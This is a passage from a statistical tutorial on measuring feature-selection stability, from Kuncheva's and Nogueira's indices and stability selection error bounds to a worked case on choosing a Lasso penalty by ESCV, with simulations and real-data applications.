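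The table gives four measures for the same two lists. Dice similarity is the share of each list that also appears in the other. Hamming similarity is the share of all candidate genes that both lists include or both leave out.

| Measure | 8 candidates | 20 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Dice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
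| Kuncheva | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Hamming similarity is nearly useless for comparing short lists drawn from many candidates. With 5,000 candidate genes, two lists of five genes with nothing in common would still score 0.998. Jaccard similarity can be high by chance when lists include most of the candidates. If a method picks nine of ten features at random, its lists have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.82.

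The number of candidates, $p$, should be the number that each refit could have selected. Suppose the group uses all 200 patients to narrow 5,000 genes down to 20, and then resamples only for the final step. Then $p$ is 20, because no refit could have selected the other 4,980. Repeating the narrowing in every refit would be better, and would make $p$ equal to 5,000.

Kuncheva's index also requires lists of equal length, which the Lasso seldom produces. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, generalized it. Let $\hat\pi_j$ be the selection frequency of feature $j$ over $B$ refits, and let $\bar k$ be the average length of the lists. Their measure is

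$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j} s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)}, \qquad s_j^2 = \frac{B}{B-1}\,\hat\pi_j(1-\hat\pi_j)$$

The variance $s_j^2$ is zero for a gene that every refit selects or that none does, and largest for a gene that half of them select. The denominator is the average variance expected if each refit drew a list of the same length at random. For the two top-five lists from 20 candidates, four genes appear in only one list and each have a variance of 0.5. The numerator is therefore 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1875, which gives $1 - 0.1/0.1875 = 0.47$, as before.

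Nogueira and colleagues require a stability measure to accept feature lists of any length, fall when selection becomes more variable, stay within fixed limits, reach its maximum exactly when all the lists are identical, and have a constant average for random lists. None of the 15 earlier measures they found met all five requirements. Two gave a perfect score even when half of the lists contained a feature that the other half lacked.

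They also derive an approximate confidence interval for $\hat\Phi$, which is useful when refitting is slow and the analyst has time for only a few refits. But if the refits use bootstrap samples from one study, the interval only accounts for the error from drawing a limited number of samples. Running 10,000 refits would make it very narrow, even though the group still has only 200 patients.

### Rankings

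An analyst can turn scores into a ranking, and a ranking into an unordered list of top features, but each step discards information. Suppose one fit ranks three features a, b, c and another ranks them b, a, c. The Jaccard similarity of their top-three lists is 1, although the two fits rank different features first.

Average overlap does depend on the order. It compares the top one, the top two and so on down to the top $k$, and averages the shares in common:

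$$AO = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features of each ranking. In the example the shares are 0, 1 and 1, so the average overlap is 2/3. If the two rankings had differed in the order of b and c instead, the average would have been 0.83, because they would have shared the top feature and one of the top two.

Average overlap does not correct for chance. For random rankings of $p$ features compared to depth $k$, it averages $(k+1)/(2p)$, which is 2/3 for three features compared to depth three. The rankings a, b, c and b, a, c also score 2/3, so they agree no better than two random orders do on average. With 5,000 genes and a depth of five, the chance level is only 0.0006.

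Kendall's tau counts pairs of features. If two complete rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for random ones. The example has two pairs in the same order and one reversed, so tau is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if the fits had swapped b and c, since tau gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. In a ranking of thousands of genes, most of them irrelevant, tau mostly reflects the order of the irrelevant ones.

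Comparing the order of pairs needs an extension for top-five lists, because some genes appear in only one list. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, used one such extension alongside Jaccard similarity and average overlap. *Comparing top k lists* (2003) counts the pairs that two lists put in opposite orders, and treats a feature missing from a list as ranked below everything in it. If both features of a pair are missing from one list, their order in that list is unknown, so the analyst chooses a penalty for the pair.

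If two top-five lists share three genes in the same order, their Jaccard similarity is 3/7 wherever those genes appear. The distance (with no penalty for unknown orders) and the average overlap depend on position. If the shared genes are at the top of both lists, the distance is 4 and the average overlap is 0.87. If they are at the bottom of both, the distance is 16 and the average overlap is 0.29. Lists with no genes in common would have a distance of 25.

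The choice of depth $k$ can also change the result. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, avoid a sharp cut-off with rank-biased overlap. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures* (2014) explains that this measure also averages the share of items that two rankings have in common at each depth, but with weights that shrink geometrically further down the ranking. The analyst has to choose how fast the weights shrink.

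Another approach is to measure how far down the ranking the order can be trusted. Conti and colleagues ran the same explanation method many times on one fixed model and recorded the distribution of each feature's score. They then looked for the largest $k$ for which the distributions of the top $k$ features were clearly separated. One could apply the same calculation to scores from refits. This measure would be useful to a team that can run experiments on only the first few genes.

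### A threshold with an error guarantee

None of these measures comes with a natural pass mark. Selection frequency does have one in a particular setting. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, whose journal version appeared in 2010, draw a random half of the patients, run a selection method such as the Lasso on it, and record the selected features. They repeat this about 100 times and keep every feature whose selection frequency is at least a threshold $\pi$. Under two assumptions, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

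$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidate features and $q$ is the average number selected on each half-sample. With 1,000 candidates, 20 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $400/(0.8 \times 1000) = 0.5$. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises it to 2. If the analyst tries several penalties on each half-sample, $q$ must be the average number of features selected under at least one of them.

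The bound is easiest to derive when the half-samples come in pairs that split the patients in two. Suppose an irrelevant gene has a 2% chance of being selected in one half. The two halves have no patients in common, so the chance that both select it is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. A pair in which only one half selects the gene adds half as much to its frequency as a pair in which both do, so the gene can reach a frequency of 0.9 only if both halves select it in at least 80% of the pairs. If the average share of such pairs is 0.0004, the chance that the share reaches 80% is at most 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. With 1,000 genes, the expected number of irrelevant genes that reach 0.9 is therefore at most 0.5.

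The two assumptions justify the figure of 2%. The first is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the selection probabilities, so each is equally likely to be selected. The second is that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing. Together they imply that an irrelevant feature's chance of selection is at most $q/p$, here 20/1,000.

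Exchangeability is a strong assumption, unlike the assumption that selection does better than guessing. It fails if one irrelevant gene is strongly correlated with a relevant gene and the other irrelevant genes are not. The Lasso may then select that irrelevant gene in 95% of half-samples, which puts it over the threshold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability is not guaranteed for real data, but they report that the bound held up well in their numerical examples. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) relies on somewhat weaker versions of these assumptions for its own bound on false positives.

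Shah and Samworth (2011; journal version 2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, dropped both assumptions. They always draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, and their bound holds for any number of pairs, even one. In exchange, it limits a slightly different quantity, the number of selected features whose chance of selection in a half-sample is low, for example no higher than the average of $q/p$. The bound therefore doesn't cover an irrelevant gene that the Lasso picks 95% of the time. Shah and Samworth defend this by arguing that resampling can only reveal which features the original method tends to select. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) tries to remove such genes by adding random noise to the features, and extends Shah and Samworth's bound to that method.

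They also made the bound tighter. The original argument allows for the worst possible distribution of the share of pairs in which both halves select a gene. If that distribution has a single peak, as it usually did in their simulations, then with 50 pairs the bound in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. A slightly stronger assumption about the distribution's shape tightens the bound further. On data from 62 samples of colon tissue, with 1,908 genes and a target of at most 0.5 low-probability selections, they selected 1.1 genes on average with the original bound and 5.1 with the improved one. The error in classifying held-out samples fell from about 22% to 16%.

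*Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) explains that the analyst chooses two of the three quantities (the threshold, $q$ and the tolerated number of errors) and calculates the third. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 and say that results differ little within that range. With a threshold of 0.9 and at most one expected error among 1,000 candidates, $q$ can be at most 28.

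The guarantee limits the average number of irrelevant genes selected over repeated studies, so a bound of 0.5 is reassuring for a list of 20 genes but not for a list of one. A gene selected in 90% of subsamples doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being relevant. The bound also depends on using half-samples, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that larger subsamples would need a different bound. The gene group's 300 lists came from subsets of 180 of its 200 patients, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, even for the gene that appeared in 97% of the lists.

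### When near-copies swap places

Suppose that every refit selects gene C and one of two near-identical genes, A1 and A2, each about half the time. Every refit then uses the signal that A1 and A2 share, but a list with A1 and a list with A2 have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3, and a selection-frequency threshold of 0.6 would keep only gene C.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example from breast-cancer data. The genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP have one of 0.994. A model that uses H3F3A and IL1RN shares no features with a model that uses EIF5B and IAPP, but the two make very similar predictions.

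The problem gets worse with more copies. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, consider several equally good measurements of one hidden cause. With ten such copies, the Lasso selects each in only about 10% of fits. In a simulation with ten weaker but independent features added, the Lasso selected many of the weak features more often than it selected the copies, although any one copy would have been more useful for prediction.

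Their remedy is to count how often a refit selects at least one member of a group. For A1 and A2, that would be 100%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had mentioned this option for genes with related functions. The analyst should define the groups without looking at the selection results. Large groups need care because they can have a high frequency by chance. If 100 irrelevant genes each have an independent 1% chance of selection, a refit will select at least one of them 63% of the time. A group's frequency is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of random groups of the same size.

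Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed groups by comparing the sets of predictions that each list of features can produce. For two single features, the similarity is the squared correlation, so H3F3A and EIF5B score 0.95 instead of 0. For longer lists, it is the trace of the product of two projection matrices, which reduces to the number of shared features when the features are uncorrelated. On one simulated data set with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection chose no features and had a test error of 17.38. Counting by group gave eight features and an error of 9.20, and their method gave twelve features and an error of 0.32. They designed this example to show the problem, so the differences in error will often be smaller. Their method also returns several alternative models, which is more informative for a biologist than one list with an arbitrary choice between A1 and A2.

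Giving credit for similar features also raises the agreement between random lists. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures that give this credit on all 16,384 possible pairs of lists from seven features. The only measure without a correction for chance gave very different results from the rest.

Before using any of these measures, the group should decide whether it cares which copy the model selects. A team that wants a cheap blood test can use either gene, but a team that wants to block one of them with a drug can't treat them as interchangeable, so the low Jaccard similarity is the right result for its purpose.

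### Judging whether a value is high

Published benchmarks for stability values are a weak guide. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) cites Kuncheva for the view that stability is high above 0.5. But her figure came from an experiment on when combining the rankings from ten runs is better than using the single most accurate run. Combining tended to work better when the stability index was at least 0.5. This pattern held for eight of ten data sets, and she said it was too early to generalize.

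Even a chance-corrected index can be well above zero when there is no signal, because the correction assumes the lists are independent, and refits share patients. Suppose none of the 5,000 genes is related to the disease or to any other gene. The group takes random subsets of 180 of its 200 patients and lists the five genes most strongly correlated with the disease in each subset. Two of these lists will share about two genes on average, so Kuncheva's index would be about 0.4 even though the data contain no signal. With random halves of the patients, the lists would share only about 0.2 genes on average.

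The group can measure this by shuffling the disease labels among the patients, which breaks any link between genes and disease but keeps the correlations between genes. It then reruns the whole check, including any gene filtering and choice of penalty, and repeats this for perhaps 100 shuffles. If the real data give an index of 0.45 and the shuffled data usually give between 0.3 and 0.5, the list's stability is not evidence of a signal. If patients come from several hospitals with different rates of disease, shuffling within each hospital is better. Otherwise, genes that differ between hospitals but have no link to disease could give the real data a higher index than the shuffled data.

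Shuffling the labels gives a poor reference for the stability of predictions. The Lasso will often select no features on shuffled labels and predict the same risk for everyone, so a good model's predictions may well vary more across fits than these do.

Shuffling the labels shows what noise can produce. To learn how stable the results of a good analysis should be, the group can simulate data with a known answer. It keeps its real table of genes, picks five, and generates outcomes from them with plausible effects and noise. Running the check on many such data sets shows how often a relevant gene of a given strength reaches a frequency of, say, 80%, and how often an irrelevant one does. If relevant genes rarely get above 50% with 200 patients, a frequency of 50% in the real data is no reason to dismiss a gene. These rates depend on the assumed effects, so it is worth trying both weak and strong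 ones.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann used partly shuffled data from 115 samples of a bacterium, with measurements of 4,088 genes and the rate at which each sample produced vitamin B2. They left six genes intact, chosen from the 200 most strongly associated with the vitamin. They shuffled the rest across samples, using the same shuffle for each gene so that the shuffled genes stayed correlated with one another. A Lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, the top four were all intact, and when they also randomized the penalties, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled gene.

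Such tests can also show how a measure depends on properties of the problem that are unrelated to the method's quality. Conti and colleagues simulated data with known importances between 0 and 0.4, and included a method that assigns importance at random as a baseline. As they added features, the importances moved closer together and the reliable part of the ranking became shorter. A ranking of 50 features may therefore look less stable than a ranking of five even if the method is equally good at both.

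The group can use these comparisons to interpret its number. How much stability is enough still depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the people who would be harmed should help the analyst judge that.

### Averages that hide unstable features

Suppose the group's refits always select the same four genes, and the fifth place goes to a different gene every time. Any two lists share four of five genes, so Kuncheva's index is about 0.80, which is excellent on the borrowed scale. But the fifth gene in the published list would almost never be selected again. The index would also be 0.80 if each of the five genes appeared in about 89% of the lists and rarely selected genes filled the remaining places, and then all five would be reasonably safe to report. The selection frequencies show which case applies, so the group should publish them next to the index.

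The same thing happens with predictions. If two fits disagree about 2% of 1,000 patients on average, every patient's class might change occasionally, or 960 patients might always get the same class while the other 40 get each of two classes half the time. A doctor would want to know who those 40 are. A histogram of $V_i$, or a list of the patients with the highest values, takes little extra work and shows whether the instability is concentrated in a few people or in one subgroup.

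### Fixing the measure in advance

There are so many stability measures that an analyst can usually find one that favors their method. Nogueira and colleagues point to an R package that offers seven measures with no guidance on which to use, and warn that researchers may choose the one that makes their method look most stable, perhaps without meaning to. Analysts can also make a method look more stable by changing how many top-ranked features they compare or how they define a group of genes.

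The group should therefore write down the measure, the depth, any groups and the comparison with shuffled labels before it runs the refits. It can test the code on simulated data first, which often shows that a measure is unsuitable. If it finds a good reason to switch only after seeing the real results, such as near-copies that keep swapping places, it should report both values and explain the change.

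## Worked case: choosing a Lasso penalty by the stability of its predictions

ESCV (estimation stability with cross-validation) is Lim and Yu's rule for picking the Lasso penalty $\lambda$. It specifies every choice discussed so far for that one purpose.

| Choice | In ESCV |
|---|---|
| Stability target | Fitted values for all $n$ observations |
| Data perturbations | Ten training sets, each without a different tenth of the data |
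| Models compared | The Lasso at 100 penalties |
| Limit set by prediction | No penalty smaller than the one cross-validation picks |
| Stability measure | Spread of the fitted values, relative to their size |

Cross-validation alone chooses the penalty only for predictive accuracy. Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) explain in *High-dimensional regression in practice* that the penalty that predicts best can let many irrelevant features into the model, and that selecting features reliably requires a larger penalty.

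An idealized example shows why. Suppose 300 features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated in the sample. Ten have a true weight of 1, the rest have a weight of 0, and the standard error of each estimate is 0.1. The Lasso then moves every estimated weight towards zero by the same amount, which depends on the penalty. Predictions are most accurate when that amount is about 0.15, but about 39 irrelevant features then keep a non-zero weight. Moving the weights by 0.3 would leave only about one irrelevant feature, but it would also shrink each real weight by almost a third and more than double the squared prediction error. Cross-validation therefore favours the smaller penalty, since the 39 irrelevant features have tiny weights that do little harm to the predictions. Their inclusion is still a problem for a biologist who reads the list to learn which features matter.

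### The procedure

1. Centre the features and the outcome, and fit the Lasso to all the data at 100 penalties. The largest penalty is just big enough to remove every feature, and each of the others is a fixed fraction of the one before.
2. Fit the Lasso to each of the $V$ cross-validation training sets (usually ten) at the same 100 penalties.
3. At each penalty, use each of the $V$ fits to predict all $n$ observations, including the block it left out.
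4. Measure how much the $V$ lists of predictions differ. This gives $ES(\lambda)$, defined below.
5. Find the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error, $\lambda_{CV}$. Among penalties at least that large, find the local minima of $ES$, where it is lower than at the neighbouring penalties, and take the lowest. If there are none, take the penalty in that range with the lowest $ES$.
6. Use the full-data fit at the chosen penalty.

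Cross-validation already requires the fits in step 2, so the extra computation is small. Lim and Yu varied $V$ from 2 to 20 and found that the chosen solution became less variable as $V$ grew, but the improvement soon levelled off. They saw similar behaviour with other perturbations, such as bootstrap samples. R users can run the procedure with HDCI's *escv.glmnet* function, which uses ten folds by default, according to its R documentation page. The function also fits an intercept by default, so centring the outcome first is safest.

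### Calculating ES by hand

Let $\hat Y_k$ be the list of predictions from fit $k$ at penalty $\lambda$, and let $\bar Y$ be the average of the $V$ lists. The variance $S$ is the average squared distance of the lists from $\bar Y$:

$$S = \frac{\|\hat Y_1-\bar Y\|^2+\dots+\|\hat Y_V-\bar Y\|^2}{V}$$

$ES$ is this variance divided by the squared length of the average list:

$$ES(\lambda) = \frac{S}{\|\bar Y\|^2}$$

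In an example with three fits and two observations, the fits at a small penalty predict (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is (2, 1), and their squared distances from it are 0, 1 and 1, so the variance is 2/3. The squared length of the average is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so $ES$ is $(2/3)/5 \approx 0.13$.

At a larger penalty, the predictions shrink to (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). Their average is (0.2, 0) and the squared distances from it are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, so the variance is only 0.013. But the squared length of the average is only 0.04, so $ES$ is 0.33.

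The second penalty looks 50 times more stable by variance alone, mainly because its predictions are so close to zero. Relative to their size, they vary more than the first penalty's, and some fits predict that the second observation is above average while others predict that it is below. The first penalty is more stable by $ES$.

Lim and Yu began with the variance alone. As the penalty fell in one of their examples, the variance rose, dipped, and then rose again. They interpreted the dip as the point where the fits converge on the real relationship, before each begins to overfit its own training set. In another example, the dip was too faint to use because the growing size of the predictions masked it. Dividing the variance by the squared length produced a clear minimum.

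This division works only if the outcome is centred. If the outcome had an average of 10 instead, $ES$ for the first three fits would fall from 0.13 to 0.0025.

### Aligning the ten paths

As the penalty $\lambda$ falls, each training set produces a sequence of Lasso solutions, called a path. To compare ten paths, the analyst has to decide which points on them correspond. The analyst can match solutions by $\lambda$, by $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights), or by $L_1$ fraction (that sum divided by its value at the end of the path, where there is no penalty).

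The fraction works worst. When there are more features than observations, the end of the path fits the training outcomes exactly, including their noise, so its norm depends heavily on which observations are in the training set. Lim and Yu computed this norm for 10,000 bootstrap samples of one simulated data set with 100 observations and 150 features. The 90th percentile was over 20% higher than the 10th. Suppose the norm at the end is 10 for one training set and 12 for another. A fraction of one half then matches a solution with norm 5 to one with norm 6, although the first is more heavily penalized.

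How the paths are matched also affects ordinary cross-validation. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5 between features, the error in the cross-validated weights was 0.967 when the paths were matched by $\lambda$, 0.958 by norm and 1.03 by fraction. The differences are modest, but matching by fraction gave the largest error at every correlation tested, and the cross-validation code in lars, a popular R package, used that method.

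Lim and Yu match by $\lambda$, partly because that lets them use a faster program. Yu describes the same method but matches by the norm. Her selection rule also differs slightly. It takes the largest norm that minimizes $ES$ and does not exceed cross-validation's choice, and it does not require a local minimum. Anyone reproducing the results should check which version produced them.

### The link to a test statistic

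Many test statistics divide an estimate by its standard error, so a value far from zero is evidence of a real effect. Yu shows that $ES$ is closely related to the reciprocal of such a statistic. The estimate is the average list of predictions, $\bar Y$. If each training set leaves out $d$ of the $n$ observations, a jackknife estimate of its variance is

$$\hat T = \frac{n-d}{d}\,S$$

The factor in front is the jackknife's correction for overlapping training sets. Writing $Z^2 = \|\bar Y\|^2/\hat T$ gives

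$$ES = \frac{d}{n-d}\cdot\frac{1}{Z^2}$$

With three folds the factor is 2, so the two hand-worked cases have $Z^2$ values of 3.75 and 1.5. Minimizing $ES$ therefore means choosing the penalty at which the evidence against the hypothesis that the features predict nothing looks strongest. This doesn't give a valid p-value, because Lim and Yu specify no distribution to compare $Z^2$ with, and choosing the best of 100 penalties would overstate the evidence even if they did.

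Because of this factor, a small $ES$ value can correspond to a large sampling variance. With ten folds the factor is 9, so an $ES$ of 0.05 corresponds to an estimated sampling variance of 45% of the squared length of the predictions. With five folds it is 4, so $ES$ values from different numbers of folds aren't comparable. The factor doesn't affect which penalty is chosen within one analysis, because it is the same at every penalty.

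### Why cross-validation is still needed

Even if the features are unrelated to the outcome, random variation in the $ES$ curve will produce a local minimum. Choosing the penalty by $ES$ alone would then select a model that fits only noise.

Very small penalties are especially risky when there are more features than observations, because each fit can then reproduce its training outcomes almost exactly. Each observation is in nine of the ten training sets, so nine fits predict its outcome almost perfectly and agree with one another, whether or not they have learned anything. Suppose the outcome is pure noise and the tenth fit always predicts the average, which is zero. $ES$ is then about 1/9, or 0.11, which is lower than in the better of the two hand-worked cases.

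Cross-validation guards against this because it compares predictions with outcomes that the fit hasn't seen. When there is no signal, cross-validation will probably pick the largest penalty, which removes every feature. ESCV can't choose a smaller penalty than cross-validation does, so it returns the empty model too. When there is a signal, cross-validation tends to select too many features, so a useful minimum of $ES$ will usually lie at a larger penalty, which ESCV can still choose.

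The restriction excludes penalties that are too small, but it doesn't limit how much accuracy the analyst may lose by choosing a larger one. The common alternative, the one-standard-error rule, does limit that loss, though it doesn't take stability into account. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (Wu and Wang, 2019) describes this rule, which chooses the largest penalty whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest.

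### Simulations

Lim and Yu tested ESCV on simulated data with 100 observations and 300 features, of which ten had true weights between 1/3 and 1. Every pair of features had the same correlation, $\rho$, and the noise had standard deviation $\sigma$. They repeated each setting 1,000 times.

The F-measure scores the selected features. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected features that are real) and recall (the share of real features that the model selects), and it equals 1 for a perfect list. Prediction error here is the typical distance between a model's predictions and the true average outcome, so it leaves out the noise. The table shows the results for $\sigma = 1$, with ESCV first and cross-validation second in each cell.

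| Correlation $\rho$ | F-measure | Prediction error | Real features selected | Irrelevant features selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.496 / 0.341 | 1.03 / 0.934 | 9.00 / 9.68 | 17.3 / 37.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.447 / 0.379 | 0.822 / 0.816 | 9.77 / 9.81 | 23.9 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.413 / 0.375 | 0.824 / 0.830 | 9.41 / 9.43 | 26.1 / 30.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.297 / 0.297 | 0.733 / 0.722 | 5.88 / 5.98 | 23.7 / 24.3 |

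With uncorrelated features, ESCV removed more than half of the irrelevant features and lost less than one real feature on average, but its prediction error was about 10% higher than cross-validation's. With less noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), it was about 14% higher. A team that only wants forecasts would do better with cross-validation in both cases.

Lim and Yu recommend ESCV mainly for correlated features, which are more common in practice. Their results only partly support this. As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9, ESCV's added prediction error nearly vanishes, but its reduction in irrelevant features also falls, from 53% to 25%, 16% and finally 2%. At $\rho = 0.9$ the two rules select almost equally many features, so they must often choose the same or nearly the same penalty.

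The benefit lasted longer when each feature was correlated with only some of the others. In one design, features fell into ten groups, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between groups. ESCV selected 23.7 irrelevant features against 29.6, and 6.88 relevant ones against 7.07. Real gene data are probably closer to this design than to one where all 300 features are correlated with each other. ESCV also tended to estimate the weights a little better when features were correlated, by about 8% in the noisiest version of the grouped design.

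Both methods selected poor lists of features at every correlation level. At $\rho = 0.5$, about 74% of the features that ESCV selected were irrelevant, against 77% for cross-validation. ESCV had the higher F-measure, 0.413 against 0.375, but neither list was accurate enough to give to a laboratory as a set of discoveries.

ESCV was also not always the best at selection. Lim and Yu compared it with the extended Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by its fit minus a penalty for each feature it uses. With $\rho = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, BIC had an F-measure of 0.726 and ESCV 0.579. But when $\sigma$ rose to 2, BIC selected fewer than two features on average and its F-measure fell to 0.065, while ESCV's was 0.356. The case for ESCV over BIC is that its F-measure drops less when the data are noisy, and an analyst seldom knows the noise level in advance.

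### Two brain-imaging studies

Yu's group applied the method to two experiments from the Gallant Lab. In both, a Lasso model predicted the signal in each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from visual features called Gabor wavelets, which are striped patches with a given position, size and orientation.

In the first study, people watched films. Yu reports results for 2,088 voxels with relatively clear signals, using 7,200 time points and 8,556 features. In the second study, a subject looked at 1,500 still photographs. Lim and Yu report results for the 500 voxels whose signals an earlier study had predicted best, using about 10,000 features. Both studies measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual signals on separate validation data.

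| | Films, 2,088 voxels | Photographs, best 100 voxels | Photographs, voxels ranked 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, cross-validation | 58.8 | 70.2 | 33.6 |
| Features, ESCV | 24.3 | 30.1 | 16.5 |
| Correlation, cross-validation | 0.506 | 0.735 | 0.347 |
| Correlation, ESCV | 0.499 | 0.730 | 0.347 |

ESCV removed more than half of the features with almost no loss of correlation. This is less impressive than it looks, because ESCV can't choose a smaller penalty than cross-validation, so it will nearly always select fewer features, whatever $ES$ measures. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so if a larger penalty halves every prediction, the squared error may rise a lot while the correlation stays the same. Lim and Yu acknowledge both points, and add that most models on the Lasso path predicted about equally well in the photograph data. They argue that correlation is appropriate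 because scale has no scientific importance there, which is reasonable for a study of what a voxel responds to.

The locations of the selected features are better evidence. Neuroscientists expect a voxel in the primary visual cortex to respond to one region of the image. For four randomly chosen voxels in the photograph study, the features that ESCV kept were clustered in one area, while those that only cross-validation selected were scattered across the picture. The Lasso had no information about position, so this is an independent check against outside knowledge. It supports using a larger penalty than cross-validation chooses, but it can't show that the penalty minimizing $ES$ is the right one, because another rule that cut the list by half might have removed the same scattered features.

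Lim and Yu also tried to get smaller models by running cross-validation with fewer folds. For the best 100 voxels, two folds gave 41.0 features, still more than the 30.1 from ESCV. For the voxels ranked 401–500, two folds gave 14.4, slightly fewer than ESCV's 16.5. They don't report whether the two-fold feature lists were clustered too, which would have been the more useful comparison.

### Immune-signalling data

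The third application had far fewer features. Biologists had stimulated immune cells and measured 22 signalling pathways and the release of seven cytokines, with about 100 samples for each cytokine. Cytokines are proteins that immune cells use to communicate. The original study had selected pathways with another regression method, then combined the results with further data to reach a final "minimal model".

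Lim and Yu used that minimal model as their benchmark. Cross-validation selected the most pathways for every cytokine, often by a wide margin. ESCV selected as many as the minimal model or slightly more, and about half as many as the original regression. It kept every pathway that the original regression had found and the minimal model had retained, except one for the cytokine TNFa that the original regression had barely selected.

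This agreement is encouraging because the minimal model drew on evidence that the Lasso did not use. But the minimal model also drew on the original regression, which used the same samples as ESCV, so we would expect some agreement. The biologists' model may also be wrong in places.

### Later comparisons

The film results date from 2013 and the others from the 2015 version of Lim and Yu's paper. Other researchers have since tested ESCV, with mixed results.

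The test most favourable to ESCV is in *ET-Lasso* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2018), which compared ESCV with the paper's own method. The simulations had 500 observations and 1,000 or 2,000 features, of which ten or fifteen were real. With 1,000 uncorrelated features and ten real ones, both ESCV and cross-validation found all ten, but 94% of the features that ESCV selected were real, against 20% for cross-validation. In the hardest setting, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.25, the figures were 76% and 17%. ESCV's lists are far better here than in the 2015 simulations, and much of the difference comes from the data. There were five times as many observations, and each real weight was 2 or −2, at least twice the size of any in the earlier study. When the signal is this strong, a wide range of penalties keeps the real features and removes most others, and ESCV evidently chooses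 a penalty in that range.

ESCV's results were less consistent on real data. When Yang and colleagues predicted customer numbers at a Chinese supermarket from the sales of 6,398 products, ESCV had a lower squared error than cross-validation (0.117 against 0.141) and used fewer products (72 against 111). It did worse than cross-validation at telling walking from standing with smartphone sensors. With 200 training records, ESCV misclassified an average of 8.7 of 497 test records using 4.5 features, while cross-validation misclassified 5.7 using 12.5 features. Yang and colleagues suggest that ESCV may have left out some features that mattered.

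Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, report the worst results for $ES$. Across 13 real data sets, choosing settings by $ES$ raised the average test error by 24.7% for sparse regression and 27.2% for decision trees, compared with cross-validation. On house-price data, the regression's squared error rose from 25.8 to 36.2.

They had to adapt the method because their regression has three settings to choose, while the Lasso has one. They chose the combination of settings with the lowest $ES$ among those that allowed no more features than cross-validation's choice, without requiring a local minimum. Dropping that requirement removes a safeguard, so the figures don't apply directly to the Lasso. The figures do show how accuracy can suffer when nothing limits its loss. The one-standard-error rule, which does limit that loss, raised the average error by only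 4.6% and 9.7% on the same data.

Cory-Wright and Gómez instead propose adding an instability penalty to the cross-validation error, based on how much the losses change when one fold is removed. They choose the penalty's weight by a second, outer round of cross-validation. The weight can be zero, which gives ordinary cross-validation. The method lowered the average test error by 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for trees, but the regression took about 611 seconds per run instead of 35. Their theory for ridge regression suggests that the instability penalty helps when the data are noisy and can hurt when the signal is strong.

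Their goal is accurate prediction, though, and they don't test whether the selected features are real. A team that wants a short list of features might accept some loss of accuracy. It should decide beforehand how much, and reject ESCV's penalty if it raises the cross-validation error by more than that.

### Checking the selected features separately

A low $ES$ does not guarantee that the selection of any one feature is stable. For example, $ES$ can be close to zero even when half of the fits select one of two near-identical genes and half select the other.

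An analyst who cares about which features the Lasso selects can choose the penalty by the stability of that selection. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, run the Lasso on many random halves of the data at each penalty. They then compute the chance-corrected index for lists of varying length and choose the smallest penalty at which it reaches 0.75. In simulations with 50 observations and 500 features, only two of which affected the outcome, the penalty chosen by cross-validation gave an index below 0.4. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) adopts the same rule.

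The cut-off of 0.75 is somewhat arbitrary, as Nouraie and Muller admit, and on some data sets the index never reaches it. For those, they take the smallest penalty at which the index is within one standard deviation of its maximum. They calculate that standard deviation across the penalties tried, so adding more penalties to the grid can change which one is chosen. Nearly identical predictors that keep replacing one another in the selected model also lower the index, so the rule may lead to a needlessly large penalty or to none at all.

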